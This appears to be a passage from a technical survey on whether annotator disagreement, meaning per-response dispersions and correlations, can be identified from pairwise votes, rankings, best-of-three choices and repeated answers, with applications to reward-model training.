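The count in the first table assumes that every vote share adds independent information. This assumption fails when all responses have the same average, because every margin is then zero and every share is one half, whatever the dispersions are. A hundred such responses supply 4,950 shares for 198 unknowns, but those shares can't be used to estimate any of the dispersions. Developers would most like to know which responses are contested when the averages are equal and the dispersions differ.

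The general check uses the derivative matrix, which has one row for each vote share and one column for each unknown. Each entry is the rate at which that share changes with that unknown. If the rank of the matrix equals the number of unknowns, every small change to the unknowns alters at least one share. If the rank is lower, some combination of small changes leaves all the shares unchanged to first order.

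Take four responses, W, X, Y and Z, with averages of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Write v for a response's variance, which is the square of its dispersion. Let δ be a small change in a response's average and ω a small change in its variance. The share for responses i and j stays the same if

(δ_i − δ_j) / (μ_i − μ_j) = (ω_i + ω_j) / (2(v_i + v_j)).

The normalization fixes W's average and variance, so neither changes. Suppose W, X and Y all have variance 1, and X's variance changes by b. The three comparisons among them then require Y's variance to change by 2b, X's average by b/4 and Y's average by b. The three comparisons with Z determine whether b can be nonzero.

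If Z also has variance 1, the comparisons with W and X require its variance to change by 4b, and so do the comparisons with W and Y. This leaves b free, so the matrix has rank 5, one less than the number of unknowns. If Z has variance 3, the comparisons with W and X require a change of 5b, while those with W and Y require 6b. Both can hold only if b is zero, so the rank is 6 and the shares determine all six unknowns, at least among nearby values. The matrix for A, B, C and D also has full rank, because C's variance differs from the common variance of the other three.

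### Why a trend in dispersion stays hidden

In the equal-variance case, the hidden changes to the four variances are 0, b, 2b and 4b, proportional to the averages 0, 1, 2 and 4. The same pattern holds for any number of responses.

Start with n responses that all have variance 1. For a small number t, change each variance to 1 + tμ and each average to μ + tμ²/4. The margin between responses i and j becomes

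(μ_i − μ_j) × (1 + t(μ_i + μ_j)/4),

and their pair dispersion becomes

√(2 + t(μ_i + μ_j)) ≈ √2 × (1 + t(μ_i + μ_j)/4).

The last factor is the same in both expressions, so it cancels. To first order, a variance that rises linearly with the average affects the votes in the same way as a quadratic change in the spacing of the averages. The rank at equal variances is therefore at most 2n − 3, and comparing 50 responses instead of 4 does not remove the rank deficiency.

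This is the only pattern that disappears in this way. Unless the averages are all the same, the comparisons within any three responses require the hidden variance changes to lie on a straight line when plotted against the averages. A contested response in the middle of the range does not fit such a line, so it is detectable at first order if its opponents are far enough away.

Suitable small adjustments to the variances and averages also cancel the second- and third-order terms, so the leading difference between the shares is proportional to t⁴. Very different parameter sets can therefore be almost impossible to tell apart.

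| Response | Average, equal dispersions | Dispersion | Average, rising dispersions | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | 7.38 | 2.41 |

Under the first set of values, annotators disagree equally about all four responses. Under the second, the best response has more than twice the dispersion of the worst, and its lead over Y is 4.34 instead of 2. Yet all six vote shares differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points between the two sets. Distinguishing the sets at two standard errors would take around ten million votes on each pair.

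Normally an estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Here the shares change with the fourth power of t, so halving the error in t takes about 256 times as many. Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues (2000), in *Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix*, analyzed models of this kind, in which the matrix that governs estimation error is one rank short. They showed that estimates converge more slowly than usual, and that the size of a departure from the singular point can be easier to estimate than the signed departure. The same is true here because the fourth power is the same for t and −t. A large sample may be enough to show that dispersions vary with quality, but not whether annotators disagree more about the good responses or the bad ones.

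An analyst is quite likely to meet this problem, because equal dispersion is the natural starting assumption. If annotators disagree equally about all responses, an unequal-variance fit can return a steep trend in either direction by chance. A narrow confidence interval from the standard method would be misleading, since that method assumes full rank.

The problem is even worse for Thurstone's common correlation. If every response has dispersion σ and every pair has correlation r, every pair dispersion is σ√(2(1 − r)). Raising r from 0 to 0.75 halves every pair dispersion, and halving the averages as well leaves every share unchanged. Five responses supply ten shares for nine unknowns, but those shares do not constrain r when the dispersions are equal.

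### Thurstone's estimates for 13 nationalities

The first serious attempt to estimate unequal dispersions used data on prejudice. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932), Thurstone reported on 250 pupils at Hyde Park High School in Chicago. Each received a printed list of the 78 possible pairs of 13 nationalities. They underlined the nationality in each pair that they would rather associate with, and were told to guess if they couldn't decide.

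He fitted Case V first and compared its predictions with the votes. For example, it predicted that 82.5% would prefer Canadians to Spaniards, and 79.9% did. The average discrepancy over all 78 pairs was 3.55 percentage points. Allowing unequal dispersions reduced the average to 2.49 points.

Case III fits better partly because it has 24 free parameters, while Case V has 12. But with 250 pupils, sampling error alone would produce an average discrepancy of about 2 points, and only Case III comes close to that level. This is reasonable evidence that the dispersions differed.

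To estimate the dispersions by hand, Thurstone used a shortcut. He converted each share into its ratio and calculated V, the standard deviation of each nationality's ratios across its opponents. A large dispersion pulls all of a group's ratios towards zero, so V is small. To a rough approximation, V is inversely proportional to 1 plus the group's dispersion. Setting the average dispersion to 1 determines the remaining constant a, and the formula becomes

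dispersion = a / V − 1.

For the 13 groups a was 0.985. V was 0.426 for the English, which gives them a dispersion of 1.31.

The shortcut does well on the four responses above. Applied to the exact shares for A, B, C and D, again counting each response as its own opponent, it gives dispersions of 0.57, 0.51, 2.22 and 0.70. The true values in the same unit are 0.67, 0.67, 2 and 0.67. The shortcut correctly gives C the largest dispersion, but it also produces small differences among A, B and D, whose true dispersions are equal. These errors come from the approximation, and sampling error would add to them.

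Thurstone wrote that the dispersions had "undoubtedly large" probable errors and that the method gave their order of magnitude. He did conclude that the pupils' attitudes varied more towards Jews than towards any other group. Case V's predictions were also least accurate for Jews, with an average discrepancy of 5.8 points, compared with 2.2 for Germans. However, he had earlier said that assuming a normal distribution was safe only for a group not split by prejudice, which is hard to assume in a survey about prejudice.

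He also proposed a graphical test. The analyst plots one nationality's ratios against another's, with a point for each shared opponent. If the dispersions are equal, the points follow a line with a slope of 1. A different slope suggests that one group has a wider dispersion. This is the same comparison that exposed C, but with eleven opponents instead of two.

A formal test of fit may not be more sensitive. Mosteller, who developed a chi-square test for Case V, warned that it can miss unequal dispersions. The test is unlikely to detect a single unusual dispersion if that response's average is near the middle of the scale. A developer should therefore not treat a satisfactory Case V fit as evidence that no response is contested.

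### Later estimators and the normal curve

Thurstone's shortcut assumes that the dispersions are not far from 1, so it is least reliable when a response is highly contested. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) removed the requirement that dispersions be relatively equal. Arbuckle and Nugent (1973) published a general estimation procedure for the law, and Takane (1980) published a maximum likelihood method for its generalized cases.

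Maximum likelihood estimation finds the averages and dispersions that make the observed votes most probable. It uses the votes directly, so it gives less weight to a ratio calculated from only two or three upsets. It can also handle a unanimous vote, for which the hand methods would need an infinite ratio.

Mackay and Chaiy (1982), in *Parameter Estimation for the Thurstone Case III Model*, generated artificial votes from known parameters and found that three estimation criteria differed significantly in how well they recovered those parameters. But no criterion can recover information that the votes do not contain. If a developer's responses all have similar averages, switching from least squares to maximum likelihood will not reveal their dispersions.

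Extra variance parameters can also take a lot of data to estimate. In *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, Maydeu-Olivares simulated respondents who each judged all 21 pairs of seven items, with a random error for each pair. When those errors shared a single variance, 100 respondents gave accurate estimates. When each pair had its own error variance, estimates of those variances were still 6% to 28% too high with 500 respondents, and he concluded that 1,000 were needed. The figures don't carry over directly to Case III, where the variances belong to responses rather than pairs, but they show that an identified model can still need ten times as much data as a simpler one.

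All of these methods assume the normal curve. For a single observer, Thurstone treated normality as part of the scale's definition, since he spaced the scale so that each specimen's values would be normally distributed. In *Thurstonian psychophysics* (1987), Iverson instead derived normality from a more general theory of random comparisons, using stability, the property that combining independent variables of a given type produces another variable of the same type. Under assumptions a reviewer called reasonable, he also reached satisfactory conclusions about the uniqueness of the Case III scale.

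Mosteller thought that departures from normality mattered little for the method of paired comparisons, which is fair for averages under Case V. Estimates of dispersion are more sensitive to the choice of curve, because the evidence for them comes mostly from lopsided votes, where different curves disagree. Suppose three responses have equal noise and follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3. Votes between neighbors split 82 to 18, and votes between the outer two split 95 to 5. A normal model with unequal dispersions can fit these votes perfectly by making the outer responses about 20% more dispersed than the middle one. This difference comes entirely from using the wrong curve, but an analyst could mistake it for mild disagreement about the best and worst answers.

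### Designs that omit some pairs

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since twenty responses make 190 pairs. In *A General Procedure for Obtaining Paired Comparisons from Multiple Rank Orders*, Gulliksen and Tucker described complete paired comparisons of many items as extremely time-consuming and fatiguing for participants. Most large studies therefore omit some pairs.

In an incomplete design, annotators must compare at least 2n − 2 different pairs. Repeating a pair makes its share more precise but does not add an equation. If every response is compared with the same number of others, that number must be at least four when there are five or more responses. Even when the numbers differ, each response must be compared with at least two others, because it has both an average and a dispersion to estimate. A chain that compares A with B, B with C and C with D is enough to rank responses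 if their dispersions are equal, but it provides only n − 1 shares, too few to determine unequal dispersions.

The comparisons also have to connect the responses. If comparisons within each of two groups identify the averages and dispersions on that group's scale, one response that belongs to both groups is enough to link the origins and units of the two scales, because its average and dispersion are known on each. Without a shared response, the design needs at least two comparisons between the groups.

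One design uses four reference responses with well-spaced averages. Annotators compare all six pairs of references and then compare each new response with two of them. With m new responses, this gives 6 + 2m shares, the minimum needed to estimate the 6 + 2m unknowns. The two references should differ clearly in average, as A and D do. The design leaves no shares for testing the model, so comparing at least some new responses with a third reference would be worth the extra comparisons.

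Adaptive designs often favor the wrong pairs for estimating unequal variances. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted an unequal-variance model to language models' choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. A complete design would need 124,750 pairs. They started with a random selection in which each outcome was compared with the same number of others, then repeatedly refitted the model and added pairs. They preferred pairs of outcomes that had close estimated averages and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

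This is a sensible way to find out which of two outcomes a model prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues report that it predicted choices more accurately than random sampling with the same number of queries. But pairs with close averages produce nearly even votes, which contain the least information about dispersion. Most of the information about dispersion must therefore come from the initial random pairs and from later pairs whose averages were further apart than expected. The checks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on temperature and the number of repeated answers concerned the averages, so they do not show whether the fitted dispersions were stable.

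*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the same model with a complete design, putting each of the 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios to a language model ten times. This design gives many more shares than the 286 unknowns require, and the pairs presumably include many clear wins as well as near-ties.

The study judged the model's quality by whether predicted and observed preferences fell on the same side of 50%. In an unequal-variance model, the predicted side depends only on which average is higher, so replacing every fitted dispersion with a random positive number would not change the accuracy. A test of the dispersions has to compare the predicted and observed shares, as Thurstone did in 1932, preferably on pairs left out of the fit.

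### Why two responses per prompt fall short

A prompt with two responses gives one vote share for two unknowns, the margin and the second response's relative dispersion. Ten thousand such prompts give 10,000 shares for 20,000 unknowns, so adding prompts never yields as many shares as unknowns. If only one annotator judges each pair, the data contain a single choice per prompt instead of a vote share.

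Estimating the variances separately for each prompt would therefore require at least four responses and all six comparisons between them. At 100 votes per comparison, that is 600 votes per prompt. The responses would also have to differ clearly in quality, and several samples from one language model may be too similar.

A reward model shares parameters across prompts instead of estimating each prompt separately. If a few features of the text determine both the average and the dispersion, thousands of pairs can outnumber the unknowns. The conclusion then depends on the assumption that each feature has the same effect across prompts.

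Suppose an answer with a worked example beats one without 80% of the time on technical prompts and 66% of the time on political ones. Fitting a model with the same margin for both gives twice the pair dispersion on political prompts, while fitting one with equal dispersion gives half the margin there.

Sharing parameters does not remove the hidden trend either. The cancellation derived above works within each pair, so it also applies to pairs from different prompts. A network flexible enough to replace each average μ with μ + tμ²/4 can offset a variance that rises with the average on all prompts at once. It is therefore hard to tell from pairs alone, using a flexible reward model, whether better answers attract more disagreement. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, models trained only on preferences did not recover both the averages and the variances.

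Knowing how much better one response is than another can add an equation. Khorasani and colleagues prove that when each comparison comes with a known margin in fixed reward units, the comparisons determine a prompt's noise scale only if some combination of them cancels the unknown rewards and leaves a nonzero known margin. A loop in which annotators compare A with B, B with C and C with A can do this, because the three reward differences add up to zero while the three known margins need not. Such a loop requires at least three responses to the prompt.

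## Do rankings reveal more than pairs?

In the previous section, a fourth response revealed C's dispersion only because the latent values were independent. Each response had a single dispersion that affected all its comparisons, so votes between C and D were evidence about votes between C and A. If latent values can be correlated, every pair has its own dispersion, and adding more responses no longer solves the problem. Asking annotators to rank three responses, or to pick the best of three in addition to judging pairs, does solve it.

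### A separate dispersion for every pair

Thurstone described two opposite effects on how a judge sees a pair of specimens. A generous mood makes both look better, while contrast makes one look worse because the other looks unusually good. He thought contrast was strong for lifted weights and shades of gray but slight for handwriting, so he set the correlation between the judge's impressions of the two specimens to zero when the specimens were complex. Zero correlation is harder to justify for two language-model answers that share a style.

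If every pair has its own correlation, n responses have n(n − 1)/2 pair dispersions and n − 1 margins, and choosing a unit removes one unknown. There are only n(n − 1)/2 vote shares, which is n − 2 fewer than the number of unknowns. Three responses give 3 shares for 4 unknowns, and fifty give 1,225 shares for 1,273 unknowns.

With A's average fixed at 0, B's at 0.51 and their pair dispersion at 1.41, an analyst can set C's average anywhere from 0.52 to 1.74 and choose C's two pair dispersions so that all three vote shares stay the same. The only limit is that pair dispersions behave like distances, so none can exceed the sum of the other two. C could therefore be barely better than B, or lead A by more than three times as much as B does. Assuming independence narrows the range for C's average to between 0.95 and 1.25.

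*Learning Correlated Reward Models* uses a similar argument to prove that pairs are insufficient. When the averages all differ, the proof changes some of them slightly and then adjusts the covariances to restore every vote share. If the change is small enough, the adjusted covariances still form a valid covariance matrix.

### When attention varies between pairs

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the same problem with a different cause. In this model, the log odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal

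default + attention × difference in reward.

The default covers effects such as the order in which the responses appear. The attention multiplier depends on the pair and is low when the important difference is hard to notice, as when one of two fluent answers contains a subtle error. Low attention moves the vote towards 50%, as a large pair dispersion does, and the votes determine only the product of attention and reward difference. If each pair can have its own multiplier, the votes can be fitted exactly by any rewards that order each pair as the majority did, and if the defaults can vary too, by any rewards.

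One of Xing's examples has three answers worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer the best answer to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer the middle answer to the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 100 votes on each pair ranks the middle answer first, because it wins 128 votes in total and the best answer wins 120.

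A correlated normal model could not produce these votes. Because its pair dispersions behave like distances, the best answer's majority over the worst must exceed the smaller of the other two majorities, unless all three are equal. Pair votes can therefore sometimes rule out the correlated model, though they cannot estimate it.

Xing also looked for distortions of this kind in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two language models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score per model, but not specifically for varying attention, because unequal dispersions also break the rule, and Xing notes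 that pooling different prompts and annotators can too. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

### What a third option adds

Suppose A, B and C have the same average, and their dispersions are still 1, 1 and 3. Every pair splits 50–50, so no number of pair votes can show that C is contested. But if annotators choose the best of the three, they choose C 42.8% of the time and A and B 28.6% each. With equal dispersions, each would win a third of the time. With 100 annotators, the gap between 42.8% and a third is about two standard errors. Full rankings show C's larger dispersion more clearly, because C comes second only 14% of the time, compared with 33% if the dispersions were equal.

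The reason is that C's two comparisons tend to go the same way. An annotator who likes C puts it above both A and B, and one who dislikes it puts it below both. Pair votes from separate annotators do not show this.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* retells an extreme case that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960. Travelers choose among a blue bus and two nearly identical red ones, and they split evenly when offered any two. When all three are available, half the travelers should still take the blue bus. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to three options predicts that only a third will, because it assumes that adding an option never changes the odds between the other two. Two samples from one language model that make the same points are like the red buses.

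The original averages of 0, 0.51 and 1.13 give a less symmetrical example. Each row below predicts the same pair votes, with 64% for B over A, 64% for C over A and 58% for C over B.

| Average of C | Pair dispersion, A and C | Pair dispersion, B and C | A best of three | B best | C best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 0.97 | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| 1.13 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| 1.50 | 4.20 | 5.05 | 6% | 38% | 56% |

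A few hundred best-of-three choices would distinguish these rows, but would not be enough by themselves to estimate all the unknowns. Three responses have four unknowns (two margins and three pair dispersions, minus one for the choice of unit), while only two of the three best-of-three shares are free because they add up to 100%. The six possible rankings have five free probabilities, which leaves one to check the model.

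Pairs and best-of-three choices together contain the same five numbers as rankings. B beats C either when B is the best of the three or when A is best and B is second, so

P(A first, B second, C third) = P(B beats C) − P(B is best of three).

One group of annotators can therefore judge pairs while another chooses the best of three, as long as both groups come from the same population.

### Why three-way data are enough

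*Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves geometrically that ranking probabilities determine all four unknowns. Only differences between latent values matter, so an annotator's values for A, B and C can be plotted as a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin, each marking where two responses tie, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The annotators' points form a bell-shaped cloud, and the share of the cloud in a slice is the probability of that ranking.

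Suppose we stretch the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The lines stay straight, but the angles between them change. The pair votes show how far each line is from the center of the cloud. For example, if 64% of the cloud is on one side of a line, the line is 0.36 from the center.

The rankings then determine the angles. Two of the lines, at known distances from the center, form a wedge on the side away from the center. The proof shows that widening the wedge's angle always increases the share of the cloud inside it, so only one angle matches the observed probability.

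These angles give the pair dispersions. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so the three pair dispersions are the sides of a triangle whose angles are those between the lines. Its sides are 1.41, 3.16 and 3.16, and its angles are 77°, 77° and 26°. The angles determine the triangle's shape but not its size, which corresponds to the free unit. Each pair's margin is its dispersion multiplied by the distance already found.

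When a prompt has a fourth response, D, the triangles for A, B and C and for A, B and D share the side between A and B, so they must use the same unit. Repeating this step puts every margin and pair dispersion for one prompt on a single scale. Responses to different prompts do not share a triangle, so the unit can still differ between prompts.

Three-way data also make the hidden trend in dispersion easier to detect. The previous section gave two sets of values for W, X, Y and Z, one with equal dispersions and one with rising dispersions. Telling them apart would take about ten million votes per pair. When annotators choose the best of W, X and Y, they choose W 4.7% of the time if dispersions are equal and 3.2% if they rise, so several hundred choices would be enough to tell the two sets apart.

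This calculation assumes a normal curve, though. A logistic model with the same votes between neighbors predicts that W wins 7% of the time, so using the wrong curve could matter more than the trend.

### Sample sizes and experiments

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* gives an estimator that is guaranteed to reach error ε if it has enough rankings, and the number it needs grows roughly with n²/ε², where n is the number of responses. Doubling the number of responses or halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rankings. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve much on this growth. The guarantee also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of any ranking of three responses. Halving γ multiplies the number of rankings in the guarantee by about 17 million, so a developer couldn't use it to plan a study.

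The experiments are more informative about practical benefits. In each test, a model saw how a person ranked four items and predicted which of two others that person preferred. On artificial data with equal averages and strongly correlated preferences, a model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79%. With random averages and the same kind of correlations, both reached 95%, so pairs are sometimes enough for good predictions.

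Best-of-three training helped less on real preferences for sushi, jokes and films. In the sushi data where every person had ranked every item, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three training, 65% with pairs, and 66% with a simple logistic model that had no correlations. On the film and joke data, best-of-three training again beat pairs, by one to five points, but did about as well as the logistic model. Fitting correlations to pairs was usually worse than leaving them out, as one would expect if the data cannot determine the correlations.

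The correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. Under the logistic model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was tuna and fatty tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. Under the correlated model, sea urchin, which divides opinion, replaced fatty tuna, and more people then found their favorite on the menu. A developer who shows users two draft answers faces a similar choice.

### From contested pairs to contested responses

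Rankings do not remove the covariance shift described earlier. A random amount added to every latent value leaves each annotator's ranking unchanged, so rankings cannot show whether C is contested or whether A and B are contested in the same way. They do determine the relative sizes of the pair variances, v. If the latent values are also independent, each response's variance follows from the formula given earlier, which for response 1 is (v₁₂ + v₁₃ − v₂₃)/2. Under independence, rankings therefore identify a contested response even when all averages are equal, which pairs cannot do.

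With three responses, the formula uses all three pair variances to calculate the three response variances, so no equation is left to test independence. A negative response variance would still rule independence out. Bunch (1991), in *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model*, gives an example with pair variances of 3.5, 1.5 and 1.2, where independence would require one option to have a variance of −0.4.

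Four responses are enough to test independence. Under independence, v₁₂ + v₃₄, v₁₃ + v₂₄ and v₁₄ + v₂₃ are equal because each is the sum of all four variances. For A, B, C and D, all three sums are 12. If B and C had a covariance of 1 because they shared a style, their v would fall from 10 to 8, and the sum that includes it would fall to 10. With n responses, there are n(n − 3)/2 such restrictions. Unequal sums rule out independence, but equal sums don't prove it, because a covariance shift leaves the sums unchanged.

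Real preferences can violate the assumption that values are independent. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt asked 294 Spanish students which of two compact cars they would rather buy, for all 21 pairs of seven cars, and kept each student's answers together. A model with free correlations fitted well, but one with independent values did not (p < 0.01), even though it gave each car its own variance. The covariances can be interpreted only relative to one another. Preferences for the Citroën AX were more strongly associated with those for the Peugeot 106, and less strongly with those for the Seat Ibiza, than with those for the Volkswagen Polo.

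A reported correlation also depends on the normalization used. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* states its theorems for latent values normalized to sum to zero on every occasion. Normalizing the independent values of A, B and C this way gives A and C a correlation of −0.82 and makes C's dispersion only 1.6 times A's. If one of ten independent items had three times the dispersion of the rest, its correlation with each of the others would be −0.30 after the same normalization. Sea urchin's negative correlation with tuna therefore does not by itself show that people who like one dislike the other. The menu result is safer, because a common shift that averages zero does not change which menu has the highest expected value.

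### Lessons from multinomial probit

Econometricians call the correlated normal model multinomial probit and use it to study choices such as commuting by car, shared ride or bus. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* presents its theorems as the first identifiability guarantees for the model, but econometricians had counted its free parameters decades earlier. For J options, Bunch counts J − 1 free averages and J(J − 1)/2 − 1 free covariance parameters, which makes four in total for three options, as above. With two options, no covariance parameter is free, although Bunch cites a published travel-choice study that assumed one was.

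A model can have the right number of parameters and still not identify them. A normalization in a 1979 textbook gave the first two options variances of 1 and a free correlation, and made the third independent of them with a free variance. Bunch credits B. R. Dansie with showing in 1985 that this normalization leaves the parameters unidentified. A correlation of 0 with a third variance of 1 makes all three pair variances equal, and so does a correlation of 0.25 with a third variance of 0.5, so choices cannot distinguish the two cases. Bunch recommends first estimating the covariances of the differences, then asking which covariances of the options could have produced them.

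Even a formally identified model can be nearly impossible to estimate. Keane (1992), in *A Note on Identification in the Multinomial Probit Model*, found that identification is "extremely tenuous" without exclusion restrictions, which require variables that affect the value of one option but not the others. Without them, very different parameters can fit the data almost equally well. *Multinomial Probit and Multinomial Logit*, a comparison of the two models for voting research, warns that this weakness is hard to diagnose and can produce plausible but arbitrary conclusions.

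Commuting surveys are especially vulnerable because each person typically makes one choice from a fixed set. For given fares and travel times, the shares choosing each of three options sum to one, so only two of them are independent. Any further information has to come from how choices change when fares and times change. A developer could create similar variation by editing one response and leaving the others unchanged. If C loses votes when a worked example is removed from it, and most of those votes go to B, the annotators who liked C probably also like B.

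Collecting both pairs and best-of-three choices reduces the problem. In the table above, the share of best-of-three choices that go to A falls from 29% to 6% as C's average rises from 0.70 to 1.50, so the likelihood is far from flat. The data are much less informative when one response almost always comes last, because some of the six rankings then rarely occur.

### Do annotators rank as the model assumes?

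The model assumes that an annotator sees one value in each response and ranks the responses by that value. It also assumes that adding a third response does not change how the annotator values the other two. Thurstone's contrast effect is a reason to doubt the second assumption, since a brilliant answer could change how two ordinary ones look beside it. The experiments with sushi, jokes and films do not settle whether this happens with language-model answers, which take longer to read and are harder to keep in mind together.

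A developer can check this by showing only A and B to one group of annotators and asking another group to rank A, B and C. If the model is right, B should rank above A in 64% of the rankings, the same share as in the direct votes. A difference would mean that the third response or the ranking task changed the judgments.

Rankings can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. A person judging separate pairs can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a ranked list cannot contain such a cycle. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt therefore add a random error to each pair when they model paired comparisons, and leave it out for rankings. In the car data this error had an estimated variance of 0.29, on a scale where two of the cars had variances of 1. Such errors bring direct pair votes closer to 50%. If best-of-three choices do not contain the same errors, combining them with direct pair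 votes will distort the estimated angles, so taking the pair shares from the rankings themselves is safer.

### What splitting a ranking loses

A developer who collects rankings can train an ordinary reward model by splitting each ranking into pairs. A ranking of A, D, B, C becomes six choices: A over D, A over B, A over C, D over B, D over C and B over C. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt use the same coding, but they keep each person's six choices together and estimate the correlations between them. For four options this gives 6 vote shares and 15 correlations, of which 4 are redundant. Training on separate pairs uses only the 6 vote shares.

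The Bradley–Terry loss adds up one term for each pair, so it depends only on how often each response beat every other response. Two sets of rankings with the same pair totals have the same loss and the same best-fitting rewards. In the example with equal averages, 1,000 rankings would put C first about 428 times, second 144 times and last 428 times. Splitting these rankings gives 3,000 pairs in which every matchup divides 50–50, so the model gives A, B and C the same reward. A reward model with a separate output for dispersion would not recover C's tendency to finish first or last from these pairs either.

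Splitting also makes the dataset look larger than it is. An annotator who puts C above A is likely to put C above B too, so the two choices are not independent. In this example, the true standard error of C's overall win rate is about 30% larger than the one calculated by treating all the pairs as independent.

Keeping the information in rankings requires a record of which pairs came from the same ranking and a training loss that uses whole rankings. For three responses, this training loss depends on the share of a two-dimensional normal distribution that falls in one wedge of the plane. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* computes that share by numerical integration over a coarse grid. Longer rankings can use the same formula because they can be split into sets of three. A ranking of five responses contains ten such sets, and the probabilities for sets of three determine every margin and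 pair dispersion up to the common unit.

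## What is learned when the same annotator answers more than once?

A ranking combines several choices that one annotator made in one sitting, so it shows how that annotator saw C at the time, but not whether they will see C the same way next week. The rankings look the same whether C's variance of 9 comes from lasting differences between annotators or from opinions that fluctuate over time. To separate the two, a developer has to record who gave each answer and collect several answers from each person, either by repeating a question or by having each person judge many pairs.

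### What anonymous votes leave open

Saravanan and colleagues describe each annotator by a lean, the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A. Someone who always chooses B has a lean of 1, and someone who chooses B 75% of the time has a lean of 0.5. The average lean is the net preference, g, and the variance of the lean across annotators is the persistent disagreement, τ. The share of judgments in which the annotator has no strict preference and, when forced to choose, picks A or B with equal probability is α.

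B's share of anonymous votes is (1 + g)/2, so the votes determine g and nothing else. A 64% share means that g is 0.28. Saravanan and colleagues prove exactly which values of the other two quantities fit:

α ≤ 1 − |g| and τ ≤ 1 − α − g².

If annotators choose B 64% of the time overall, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.92. At 0, every annotator chooses B 64% of the time. At 0.92, 64% of annotators always choose B and the rest always choose A.

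### The covariance of two answers

Now suppose that each annotator answers the same question twice, and code a choice of B as 1 and a choice of A as −1. For an annotator with lean ℓ, each answer averages ℓ. If the two answers are independent apart from that lean, their product averages ℓ². Across all annotators the product averages g² + τ, because the average of a square is the squared average plus the variance. Subtracting g² gives

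covariance of the two answers = τ.

The derivation doesn't assume a normal or logistic curve. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − g²)/2, while the same annotator, asked twice, gives different answers with probability (1 − g² − τ)/2. The gap between these rates is τ/2. If one response gets 64% of the choices, different annotators disagree 46% of the time. If annotators also contradict themselves 19% of the time, the gap is 27 percentage points and τ is 0.54.

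The three populations behind a 50–50 split now look different.

| Population | Anonymous votes | Same answer when asked again | "No preference" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50–50 | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Repeats single out the divided population. They can't distinguish random answers from ties, which requires a "no preference" option.

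Two answers per person also give only the average and variance of the leans, not their full distribution. Suppose half the annotators choose B 75% of the time and the other half choose A 75% of the time. Or suppose one in eight always chooses A, one in eight always chooses B, and the rest answer at random. In both populations τ is 0.25 and annotators repeat their answer 62.5% of the time. A third answer doesn't help distinguish them, and with four answers the share who never change is 32% in the first population and 34% in the second. A developer deciding how many users need a personalized model would need many repeats to tell which population is real.

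A large τ also does not show that annotators hold different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently but disagree with the other, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

### How many repeats are needed

Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who sorts questions into three groups. If α is above a threshold, the developer asks again in a richer format. If α is low but τ is above a threshold, the developer personalizes. If both are low, the developer treats the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. To sort all Q questions correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to collect, for each question,

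- (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
- (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) anonymous votes, and
- (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) answers with a "no preference" option.

A simulation tested the idea on 360 questions, with both thresholds at 0.15. A third of the questions had low τ and low α, a third had a τ of 0.35, and a third had an α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of net preferences, so anonymous votes could not distinguish them. Γ was 0.13, and for 95% confidence the formulas require about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 anonymous votes per question. The simulation used 512 anonymous votes and between 2 and 64 of each of the other kinds of answer. Repeats alone identified the questions with persistent disagreement but could not distinguish ties from noise. Repeats and "no preference" answers together recovered all three groups.

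The bounds are therefore very cautious, but 64 repeats is not many. The standard error of τ is at most about 1/√n for n repeated pairs when anonymous votes are plentiful. With 64 repeats, the estimate for a question whose true τ is 0.02 would still exceed the 0.15 threshold about 15% of the time. The simulated answers followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test confirms the mathematics but is not evidence of how people behave.

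When there are few anonymous votes, the simple estimate of τ is also too low on average, by (1 − g²) divided by the number of votes. With five votes and a 64% share, this bias is 0.18, more than the threshold. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction.

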